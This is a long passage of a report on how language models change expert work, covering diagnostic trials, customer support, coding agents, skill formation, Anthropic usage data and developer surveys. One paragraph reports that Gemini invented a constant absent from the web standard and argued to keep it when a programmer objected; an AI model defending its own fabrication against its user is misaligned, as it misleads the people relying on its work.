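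The trial did not test the tool alone, but it suggests another way designers could be replaced. In the second analysis, product managers without the tool took about 26 minutes longer than designers without it. Figma Make cut the product managers' time by about 22 minutes, leaving them only four or five minutes slower than designers working by hand. A company might therefore need fewer designers, even without automating design, because product managers can now do some of their simpler work. Researchers who compare only an expert alone, a model alone and an expert with a model would miss this.

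The substitution may be limited. Somebody had already decided what these screens should look like, which is a large part of a designer's job. Even with the tool, roughly a quarter of product managers failed to finish the comment panel, while about nine in ten designers across the two groups finished it.

### Is an expert with a model always best?

The claim that a person working with AI always does better than either alone is false. In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and her co-authors, the pairs did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by a small margin of 0.23 standard deviations. The pairs did better only when the person was the stronger partner, as the example of the doctor and the model would lead us to expect.

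The type of work also mattered. The losses were in tasks that required a decision, such as choosing a diagnosis. The average was positive in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, but there were too few of these experiments to be sure the gain was real. This fits the contrast between diagnoses and plans in the OrthoPilot study. Experts writing a document can combine the good parts of their own work and the model's, which they can't do when they have to side with the model or against it.

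The review mostly covers older kinds of AI, but the more recent medical trials leave the same impression.

| Trial | Expert alone | Expert with model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, GPT-4 | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Li and colleagues, OrthoPilot, most experienced doctors | 65% | 76% | 80% |

The scores come from different tests, so they can be compared only within a row. In each row, doctors who had the model did at least slightly better than those who didn't, which would give a hospital choosing between those two options good reason to buy it. If the hospital could legally use the model alone, as in the last column, it would have reason to ask what the doctors were contributing. The trials show that people don't necessarily adopt a better answer when they see one, and the improvement in the second row suggests that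 design can change how often they do. They don't show that doctors must always lower a good model's score.

A hospital could also divide cases between a model and a specialist, instead of asking one doctor to judge every answer the model gives. If the model is reliably better at common fractures and worse at rare tumours, the hospital could give it the fractures and send the tumours to the specialist. This arrangement would do well on tests, but it would partly replace the specialist, who would no longer see the fractures.

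### Work that the scores leave out

Doctors can fairly object that these trials test only part of their work. By the time a case is written, someone has already listened to the patient, noticed signs such as a wince when he turns, and chosen what to record. The case usually includes the relevant facts and leaves out most of the irrelevant ones. MAI-DxO's simulation partly answers this objection because the system had to ask for information, but its simulated patients could not be confused, frightened or unwilling to mention how much they drink. A model that scores 80% on written cases might do worse if it had to gather the information itself.

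The objection is a stronger argument for keeping doctors than for having them do every task they do now. A nurse could examine the patient and enter the findings for a model to interpret, just as a radiographer takes an image for a radiologist. Doctors also miss information. For example, a patient may tell a machine something that he would be embarrassed to tell a person.

Responsibility is harder to hand over, because somebody has to answer for a wrong diagnosis, explain the options and accept that a patient may refuse the best one. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that this also limits how much time a model can save. In the study, a small language model, Qwen3-8B, drafted reports for patients with long-term illnesses, explaining how well they were keeping to their treatment and what they should do next.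 Three doctors reviewed 24 of these reports, which would normally take at least 15 minutes each to write.

The drafts were about as good as the doctors' own reports, averaging 4.86 on a scale where 5 meant equal quality. The doctors changed only about 8% of the content. One draft raised a minor concern, and none contained a dangerous error. But the doctors felt that the drafts saved them essentially no time or effort, giving an average rating of 4.79 where 5 meant no change.

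Zhang and colleagues call this an accountability paradox. The doctor remains liable for every sentence, so she reads them all, however accurate the previous drafts were. They add that malpractice insurance often excludes incidents involving AI. In the checking formula, the failure rate had fallen close to zero, but checking still took about as long as writing.

Three doctors are too few to establish how common this is, and the researchers asked them about time instead of measuring it. METR's trial with programmers showed how wrong such impressions can be. The nurses and doctors at Ruijin Hospital were also responsible for their patients, yet they reported spending less time on documents. Zhang's explanation is still plausible, and it implies that a more accurate model won't save much time unless doctors are allowed to check less.

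An expert can keep her job because she is responsible for the result, even if she does nothing to improve it. If a doctor approves whatever the model recommends, the patient can sue her for a mistake but hasn't received a second opinion. If she overrules the model on instinct, the patient may be worse off than with the model alone. The law could also make the maker of a diagnostic system liable for the system's mistakes, which would give hospitals one less reason to pay a doctor to approve its recommendations.

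David Reich, the chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, told TechSpot that the model in the emergency study might be ready for use, but that it was still unclear how to introduce it in ways that improve care. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly. According to EconoTimes, researchers will compare its assessments with those that doctors make independently. The study should show how well the system obtains information from real patients. It again won't test doctors using the system, so it cannot show whether they would do better than the system alone.

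## Whether beginners or experts gain more, and what happens to skill

In the OrthoPilot study, the least experienced doctors gained more from the system's help than the most experienced did. The first large studies of language models at work found the same pattern, often more strongly. But in some kinds of work, people who were already good at the job gain more, because they can tell which of a model's suggestions to use.

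### Customer support and office writing

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 customer support workers at a large company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. Mainly between autumn 2020 and winter 2021, the company gave some of them a tool that suggested replies during chats for them to use, edit or ignore. The tool was built on GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's.

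Workers received the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't. The tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in the number they solved, and the quality of their work fell slightly. New workers who had the tool were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that workers without it took eight to ten months to reach.

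The tool's maker had trained it on past chats and given extra weight to those of the top performers. Much of their skill, such as knowing when to ask another question or how to calm an angry customer, is hard to write down as rules. A model can learn it from examples, though, and beginners can then benefit from the model's suggestions. The best workers had little to gain from suggestions based on their own habits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the suggestions distracted them, or led them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt the workflows of top performers.

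*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Noy and Zhang, reports an experiment from January and February 2023 in which 453 marketers, consultants, managers and other professionals did short writing tasks, such as press releases and delicate emails. Each person did two tasks, and half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for the second. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time than the others, and graders rated their work 18% higher. With ChatGPT, people who had done badly on the first task gained one to two points on a seven-point scale, while those who had done well got the same grades as before but finished about ten minutes sooner.

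Most of the people who used ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing, and their grades were no higher than those of raw ChatGPT output. By the definitions used here, the model mostly replaced people at this task. This also explains why the weakest writers gained most. If everyone submits the same model's draft, each person's gain is the difference between the draft's grade and the grade they would have earned alone. If the draft would earn a 5, a writer who would have earned a 3 gains two points, and one who would have earned a 5 only saves time. If a later model's draft would earn a 6.5, both writers get higher grades without improving the draft.

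Large gains for beginners are therefore weak evidence of what will happen to experts. The software company could hire more beginners, keep its best people for unusual problems or let a model answer customers directly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on pay or overall hiring to show which it chose. Noy and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks suited ChatGPT unusually well, because the tasks required no knowledge of a particular company and no strict factual accuracy. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who were not using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful there, mostly because it lacked knowledge specific to their jobs.

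### Choosing among suggestions

Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found the opposite pattern among 640 Kenyan business owners between May and November 2023. Half could use WhatsApp to ask questions of an assistant built on GPT-4, which gave three to five pieces of advice each time. The others received a standard business guide. On average, the assistant had no measurable effect on revenue and profits. But owners whose businesses had been performing below the median did nearly 10% worse with it, while the rest may have done more than 15% better. The loss and the difference between the groups were statistically significant, but the gain on its own narrowly missed the usual threshold.

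The weaker and stronger business owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most*, the weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertisements, which can reduce profits. The stronger owners more often made changes that suited their business. One worked out how to get backup power during blackouts, and another added gaming accessories to an internet café.

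The same advice can have opposite effects, depending on which suggestions an owner follows. Suppose each good suggestion raises profits by 15% and each bad one lowers them by 10%. An owner who picks a good one 80% of the time can expect a gain of 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10%, while an owner who does so 20% of the time can expect a loss of 5%.

It is less certain why the two groups chose differently. In a February 2024 version of the paper, Otis and colleagues thought the weaker owners had done worse because they asked about harder problems, but they later dropped this explanation. Money may also have mattered, since a struggling owner may not be able to afford backup power. The stronger owners were not necessarily veterans, as the median participant was 26 and had been in business for a year.

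Otis and colleagues argue that earlier experiments left little room for judgement because they used well-defined tasks, where a model's suggestions tended to be all good or all bad. A beginner in customer support could safely follow most of what the tool proposed. If this argument is right, judgement matters most while models give a mix of good and bad advice, and will matter less as the bad advice disappears. The assistant in Kenya received only what owners typed into WhatsApp. A current model that could read a shop's accounts might not suggest a ruinous discount.

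### Experience with coding agents

Agents require more judgement from the user than autocomplete does, because the user has to decide what the agent should do and whether it has done it. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied companies that used the agent in the code editor Cursor in 2025. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that programmers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often, whereas less experienced programmers had accepted more code from autocomplete. Experienced programmers were also more likely to ask the agent for a plan or an explanation, according to LeadDev. They may have accepted more of the agent's code because they gave clearer instructions or chose more suitable tasks, but a higher acceptance rate does not prove that they gained more.

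*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 developers with at least three years of professional experience and surveyed 99. The developers planned the AI agents' work, gave the agents only a few tasks at a time and kept them away from the most important business logic. A beginner might not know which parts of a program to keep agents away from.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives more direct evidence from about 400,000 sessions with its agent Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Digital Applied's *Domain Expertise Is the New Moat in Agentic Coding* (2026) gives the study's main figures. Claude took 2.4 times as many actions per instruction for experts as for novices, and 33% of experts' sessions had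 a verified success, compared with 15% of novices'. Software engineers succeeded in 34% of their coding sessions and people in other occupations in 29%.

Knowledge of the subject mattered more than knowledge of programming. An accountant who knows exactly how a tax rule works can tell Claude what to build and notice when the result is wrong. This benefits accountants more than the programmers they used to ask. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it benefits if professionals believe the product makes their knowledge more valuable. It also didn't assign the tasks, so experts may have brought problems that were easier to specify.

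An expert may gain little from a language model because she is already fast, or because she hasn't yet learned how to direct it. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers in industry tried an agent on two separate days. It did not help them finish more tasks, work faster or write code that functioned better. The researchers think inexperience with agents was a major reason, and the agent's disadvantage in code quality and readability shrank by the second day. The only task on which developers did at least as well with the agent on both days was a repetitive one. In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed programmers most on the tasks they knew best.

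### Automating the easy or the hard part of a job

The workers who gain most from a tool at first may not be the ones whose pay rises. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that pay depends on which tasks a machine takes over. Most jobs combine tasks that require training with others that almost anyone could do. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise on average. Fewer people can do it, so pay rises and employment falls. If the machine takes over the hard tasks, people with less training can do the remaining work, so more of them enter the occupation and pay falls.

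Their main example compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks in the United States between 1980 and 2018, when computers transformed both jobs. Computers took over basic bookkeeping, which left accounting clerks with the problems that required specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost skilled tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting and stocking.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
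|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employment, 2018 | 1.11 million (−31%) | 1.48 million (+175%) |
| Real hourly pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Real hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 (+39%) | $12.43 (−13%) |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured the expertise a task requires by how rare and specialised the words in its official description were, and compared descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018.

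The O-ring argument also predicts that partial automation can raise the pay of the workers who remain. Autor and Thompson add that fewer workers may remain, so technology can enhance an expert's work while her occupation shrinks. They acknowledge that limited demand for bookkeeping is another possible reason the number of accounting clerks fell. Their model excludes this possibility by assuming an elasticity of demand above one.

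Language models could have both effects, because the same task may be easy in one job and hard in another. Reviewing documents is routine for a senior lawyer but may be the most skilled part of a paralegal's job. The support tool seems to have taken over part of the hard work, since it gave beginners some of the skill that had set the best workers apart. Thompson makes a similar point in MIT Sloan about taxi drivers. Satellite navigation made their knowledge of the streets unnecessary, which led to lower wages and many more drivers. A model that diagnoses well could do the same to doctors, although licensing keeps untrained people out of medicine. The theory also assumes that people still have to do the occupation's remaining tasks, so it would not apply if an agent could do all of them.

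### Learning with and without AI

An expert can direct and check a model because she learned to do the work herself. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people still learn when a model helps them. They ran the study at Anthropic with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for help. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

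The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic. The paper's figure of 4.15 points out of 27 implies a slightly smaller gap of about 15 percentage points. At every level of experience, programmers who used the assistant scored lower on average. They also did not save a significant amount of time, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

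The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the median programmer with AI ran into one. Fixing their own mistakes probably taught the group without AI how Trio works. Losing skill at finding errors is worrying because people need it to check code that a model has written.

Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

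| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

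Averaged by person, the first three groups scored about 33%, and the last three scored about 69%, which is roughly what people without AI scored. This suggests that a model need not harm learning if people use it to understand the work. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn or have known more to begin with.

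The experiment lasted about an hour, and the participants didn't need to know Trio afterwards. Somebody whose job depended on it might have tried harder to learn. But Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less involvement from the user.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found evidence of lasting learning. When the support tool broke down, its users still finished chats faster than they had before getting it, and the improvement was larger after a few months of use than after one month. Only workers who had followed its suggestions closely from the start showed this benefit. They had seen many times how customers responded to a better reply, whereas a programmer who pastes in working code may never find out why it works. The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide, because breakdowns were rare and the researchers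 could measure only how long chats lasted, not whether workers solved the customer's problem.

Other studies found that the benefit lasted only while people had AI. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which people wrote better with AI but did no better on later tasks without it. They also cite Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an "exoskeleton" for consultants without technical training. The consultants could do data science with AI but could no longer do it once they lost access.

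### Where future experts will come from

Beginners have traditionally learned by doing the simpler work that senior people didn't want. A company that gives this work to a model can save money now, and other companies may share any later shortage of experts, because experts often change employers. Fewer beginners may be hired, and those who are hired may learn less, so the supply of experts could shrink. Employment of young people has fallen in some of the jobs most exposed to AI, but researchers disagree about how much of the fall AI caused.

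ChatGPT is only four years old, so nobody can yet observe the effect on the number of experts. Suppose it takes ten years to become an expert and experts then work for thirty. If employers halve their intake of beginners today, the number of experts stays the same for ten years, then falls each year by about 1.7% of the original number. Twenty years from now, it is about 17% lower. In the meantime, companies could report that AI makes their experts more productive while they train too few people to replace them.

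Measurements that would give earlier warning are also scarce. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews studies of learning and large datasets on AI use, and proposes ways to measure how people's unaided skills change. It illustrates the difficulty of measuring this with students who scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams without it. The difference may not be due to AI, because the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and how much they counted.

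Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, looked for signs of AI use in competitive programmers' practice records, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick corrections. Among newer programmers who reached a major university contest that bans AI, those whose records had shifted most towards this pattern tended to do better without AI. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds let through people who had used AI to support their practice and excluded those who had used it to avoid practising. That would be a selection effect, so the result doesn't show that AI helps most learners. The pattern could also reflect growing skill, since better programmers need fewer attempts.

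Language models could also run short of expert examples to learn from. The best support workers in Brynjolfsson's study followed the tool's suggestions more often over time, although this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Those chats were training data for later versions of the tool, so if the best workers stop writing their own answers, the tool will have fewer good solutions to new problems to pass on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no decline in the tool's quality during their study but thought it could happen later.

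A smaller supply of experts would matter less if models improved fast enough to reduce the need for them, just as accountants no longer need to add long columns of figures by hand. But a company that plans on this is betting that models will be reliable before its experienced staff retire. If they aren't, the remaining experts will be scarce and well paid, and training their successors will take years. Employers who want to avoid this need to know which juniors are learning. Yao's distinction between supporting practice and avoiding it implies that employers can't judge this from work done with AI, because two people can produce the same result with very different skills. Employers would have to test people without AI from time to time.

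## How practitioners use the models and what they report

In most experiments, researchers choose the tasks and decide who may use a model, whereas at work people mostly make those choices themselves. AI companies' usage records show some of the tasks workers give the models, and surveys and personal accounts show what workers think of the results.

### Handing over a task or working on it together

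Anthropic publishes a series of reports, the Anthropic Economic Index, on how people use Claude. To protect privacy, a model reads the sampled conversations and sorts each into one of five types.

| Type | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Asks for a finished result, such as a translation | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Has Claude edit an email, then make it more casual | Automation |
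| Task iteration | Develops the work together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Validation | Has Claude comment on the user's own work | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Augmentation |

"Augmentation" here describes how a conversation went, whereas Vaccaro and her co-authors use the word to mean that the person did better with AI than without it.

In September 2025 Anthropic reported that about half of conversations on Claude.ai, its website for individual users, were automated. The figure was 77% for businesses using the API, which lets a company's own software send requests to Claude. Augmentation on Claude.ai rose slightly, from 52% of conversations in November 2025 to 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that automation in the API data fell sharply over the same three months.

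Part of the change comes from how Anthropic counts tasks, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people are handing over less work. Programmers have been moving from the website to the agent Claude Code, which splits a job into many small API requests, and Anthropic labels each request as a separate task. PPC Land attributes the fall in API automation to this kind of shift in how workflows are classified.

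People also delegate more when they use an agent. In June, Anthropic (2026) found that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article on its chat products had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, whereas the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. The share of automated conversations on the website could therefore stay flat while the people most willing to delegate move their work to agents.

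Even when people use an agent, they often hand over only part of the work. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 coding sessions, people made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A typical session had about four prompts, and Claude took around ten actions after each. But the study excluded the most automated sessions, those that run without a person.

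### Why "handed over" does not mean "replaced"

People give Claude many tasks that nobody would have been paid to do. About 35% of conversations on weekdays and nearly half at weekends are personal. Some work tasks would also have gone undone. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and found that they were using Claude for jobs they had previously neglected.

The shares are also based on the number of conversations, not the hours of work involved. Suppose that in 47 of 100 work conversations, people hand over tasks that would take a person five minutes, and in the other 53 they get help with tasks that would take an hour. Automation then makes up 47% of the conversations but 7% of the hours. If the tasks handed over would instead take an hour and the others five minutes, automation makes up 91% of the hours.

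Anthropic also can't see what happens before and after a conversation. If a lawyer requests a memo with a one-line prompt and then spends an afternoon correcting it, the conversation appears in the records as automation. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, says Claude can put together an overview of research in minutes, but the overview's value depends on whether the user can judge it.

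Conversely, a conversation that counts as augmentation may replace somebody outside it. When Anthropic surveyed Claude users in spring 2026, 27% said AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. A shop owner who works through a lease with Claude is augmenting her own work, but she might otherwise have hired a lawyer.

Handing work to a model does sometimes replace workers. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, describes a company that began using an agent to check documents against its approval rules and then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Its requests to Claude might look just like those of a company that had never checked its documents before, so someone would have to ask the companies whether people would otherwise have done the work.

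Another weakness of the records is that they come from a vendor. They cover only people who use Claude, Anthropic chose the categories, and Claude judges whether a conversation succeeded. By that measure, people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, or 3 to 4 points more often on comparable tasks. They also delegated less and collaborated with Claude more. They may have learned from experience that this works better, but people who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude and dropped out of the data.

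### What programmers say

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, asked respondents to its annual survey how much they trusted what AI tools and agents produced for them at work. The *Developer Survey 2026*, published in October, had 30,903 respondents in 169 countries.

| Answer | Share of 14,304 |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify the output | 48% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16% |
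| For low-risk work tasks only | 16% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 7% |

Stack Overflow announced that programmers' trust in AI had risen from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026, but the two figures aren't comparable because it changed the answers people could choose from. The 87% includes people who trust AI only with low-risk tasks. In the 2026 survey, nearly half of the programmers trusted AI when they could easily check its work, and only 7% would trust it with important decisions.

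The way they use AI fits those answers. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI mainly use it to write code in areas they already know, and 61% use it to find errors. Only 20% use it to release or run live systems, where a mistake reaches customers immediately. Experts can check code quickly in areas they know well, but they can also write it quickly themselves, so AI may save them little time there.

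Among respondents who use coding assistants or agents, 73% use them every day. About a third of people who use any AI tool daily spend at least four hours a day with it. In a separate Stack Overflow poll in April 2026, 37% of respondents used agents at work every day, compared with 14% in its 2025 survey.

Our World in Data points out that the respondents are not a random sample, because frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. In 2026 this may exclude some of the heaviest AI users. Of those surveyed, 64% said they visited the site less often for simple questions, and programmers who now put all their questions to a model may not have seen the survey.

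Checking was already a common complaint a year earlier. More than 1,100 developers answered a Sonar survey in October 2025. *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* concluded that faster code generation had not brought the large productivity gains many had expected, and that verification was the new bottleneck. Sonar benefits from that conclusion because it sells software that checks code, but He and colleagues found similar pressure on reviewers in a company's own records.

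### Other professions, managers and staff

Anthropic's spring 2026 survey included people outside programming and linked the answers of about 9,700 respondents to their use of Claude, so researchers can compare what people say with how they work. About 30% of respondents had computing jobs and 23% were managers, both far above those groups' shares of the American workforce, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also excluded people who rarely used Claude, so the answers come from regular users.

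Of these users, 86% said AI made them faster, 82% said it widened the range of work they could do and 69% said it improved quality. More than a third expected that AI could do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. People with at least 15 years' experience gave lower estimates of the share of their tasks AI could already do than people in their first year, by about 10 percentage points. When asked what AI would never be able to do, they mentioned judgement, knowledge of the situation, building trust and managing people.

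The respondents who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding another job. They were also more likely to say that AI made their skills more valuable. This could be because Claude enhances their work or because enthusiasts delegate more, and Anthropic can't rule out the second explanation. Respondents worried more about others than about themselves. Over a third thought a junior colleague had more than a 60% chance of losing their job within a year.

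Some claims about time saved are much larger. Atlassian (2025), which sells project management software, surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in six countries. Of the developers, 99% said AI saved them time, and 68% said it saved more than ten hours a week. Someone who saves ten hours of a forty-hour week could do a third more work in that week. Some of the developers may have done so, but the misjudgements in METR's trial are a reason to check such estimates against output.

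Managers and staff may also give different answers because they use the models differently. In Stack Overflow's April 2026 poll, 50% of senior executives and 52% of software architects said they used agents every day, compared with 40% of developers. An executive who uses an agent to summarise reports could easily overestimate how much time it saves an engineer who has to make its code work.

Staff also have reasons not to report the time they save. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026) explains that the researchers chose the companies for variety, including law firms, manufacturers and hedge funds, and not to represent the economy. One executive discovered that employees were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. Huxiu's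 *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), which retells this story, adds that of the uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs, 7% helped employees directly, and only 1% gave them more rest.

Employees who expect more work or a smaller team if they report time savings will not report them to their manager, though they may still do so in an anonymous survey. A company that asks its own staff could therefore find smaller savings than a vendor that surveys the same people anonymously.

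### Work that lands on colleagues

People's estimates of how much time they save can also miss the time their colleagues lose. Interviewees told Anthropic about "Claude grenades", long AI-written documents that heavy users send to their colleagues. Huxiu describes people sending the IT department seven pages of generated instructions, or using Claude to email the whole company. One recipient eventually announced that he wasn't going to read their AI emails.

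Suppose Claude saves the sender half an hour on such an email, but each of five recipients needs ten extra minutes to work out what it means. The company loses 20 minutes overall, even though the sender can truthfully report saving 30. If fifty people receive it, the company loses nearly eight hours.

Recipients lose even more if they rely on something wrong. One company's chief investment officer knew the subject well enough to notice that an AI-generated financial forecast used outdated assumptions. An executive at one of the companies complained that a mediocre engineer with AI was a danger to the public, presumably because such an engineer can now produce far more work for others to repair.

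These anecdotes come from people at companies that chose to buy Claude, and they don't show how common the problem is. But they suggest that surveys should measure how much time people spend on other people's AI output, as well as how much time they save by using AI themselves. Better models would fix the outdated forecast, but not necessarily the seven-page memo, which may be accurate and still waste its readers' time.

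### Accounts from individual users

First-hand accounts are most useful for details such as what kind of code someone no longer writes, or a rule that the model made up. People can know these details even when they misjudge how many minutes the model saved.

Domenic Denicola, who took part in METR's 2025 trial, maintains jsdom, a program of more than a million lines that imitates most of a web browser. Over several weekends that spring he completed 19 tasks, nine of them with AI allowed, mostly using Cursor's agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro. He found that the agents did not follow the conventions of the surrounding code, so he had to keep checking and correcting their work. At one point Gemini added a constant that did not exist in the official web standard, and when he objected, it generated arguments for keeping it.

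Denicola found repetitive jobs more engaging with AI, but he didn't think it made them faster. He thought it would be better to write detailed instructions, run agents on all nine tasks at once and review each agent's work while the others ran. Many programmers have since adopted this way of working, which METR had not designed its trial to measure.

By November 2026, one experienced user had very different complaints. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and describes the results in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He gave the model whole projects with very short instructions. It turned a small USB keyboard into a games console on the first attempt, although he knew of no public instructions for doing so.

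Mollick also told Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about planned parks and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had submitted the plan. But he stopped the experiment before the business had any customers, and he thought a real attempt would need a few hours of human work a week.

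For a third project, Fable rebuilt a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick thinks the resulting website would have taken people months, and neither he nor other AI models found major errors in it. But the first version, though accurate, was dull. When he asked for something beautiful, Fable produced a childish game. It also explained the poems confidently without taking into account what Auden had written about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it but had not identified any of them itself.

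Mollick's corrections were mostly matters of taste, unlike Denicola's, which were to code. Mollick's took little time, and the result would have been much worse without them, so this is enhancement by the definition used here. But nobody lost work, since he would hardly have paid a team for months to build a website about Auden. An employer might also have accepted the dull version.

An engineer at Ramp, which makes software for managing company spending, had Fable do a larger share of his ordinary work. In Anthropic's *Q&A*, he says he gave it "the deep critical problems" in a very large program, including untangling files that depended on one another in circles and making the program load its parts only when needed. Fable made a lot of progress on both, and his company merged much of the code. Anthropic sells the model and published the interview on its own website, where it would be unlikely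 to publish a failure, but merged code is better evidence than an impression of having saved time.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that agents logged six hours for every hour worked by employees in August. That ratio exaggerates the agents' share of the work, because ten agents running at once for an hour log ten hours while their supervisor logs one. Reading everything the agents write would take even non-technical employees half of their working week, so staff can't read it all.

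Managing agents has become a separate task for employees, rising from 10% to 22% of their sessions with Claude, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) makes the stronger claim that managing agents takes up 22% of employees' time. It also reports researchers' doubts about why Anthropic published such a study just before its share offering.

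A team described in the Anthropic study lost a task to AI, but its members kept their jobs. They used to write short texts for the company's website, such as the greetings on Claude.ai. In spring 2026 they began having AI write these texts, and then moved on to writing instructions and tests for Claude. Keeping them employed was easier at a fast-growing AI company than it would be at a struggling newspaper.

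Mark Pike, a lawyer at Anthropic, says AI has transformed his work in less than three years. Legal Business expects companies to send less work to outside law firms as in-house lawyers like him complete more routine tasks themselves. Pike accepts that firms may have to rethink charging by the hour. AI could therefore enhance his work while replacing some of the outside firms' work, and an interviewer who spoke only to Pike would hear mostly about the enhancement.

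Other people deliberately limit what they use AI for. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard by describing it to a model, but dropped the idea after working out the costs. Other interviewees had built working tools this way, including a quality inspector at a chemical plant who didn't know his program was written in Python until Claude told him. But someone has to maintain such a tool after its author moves on, and that can cost more than building it.

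The director gave up one project but did not stop using AI. Anthropic interviewed only its own customers, so it was unlikely to find anyone who had stopped using AI. Stack Overflow's survey comes closer to finding such people, since 12% of programmers in it do not trust AI for most of their work. Some employers also restrict their workers' use of AI. In 2025, Denicola worked on the Chrome browser at Google, which did not let him use outside tools such as Cursor or Claude Code in his day job.

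## How models do on professional jobs without an expert

When people use a model at work, they usually choose what to give it and correct what comes back. Researchers can remove that help by giving a model a whole job and comparing the result with professional work, as Microsoft did when it tested MAI-DxO on diagnosis. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's Automation Reports are three such tests that cover a much wider range of work. Since autumn 2025, the leading model's score has ranged from 2.5% to 82%, depending on the test and the date. The models improved greatly over that time, but the tests also define success differently.

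### GDPval

OpenAI published GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, in September 2025. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and chose the occupations with the highest total earnings among those that people do mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work, and other experts reviewed each task at least three times.

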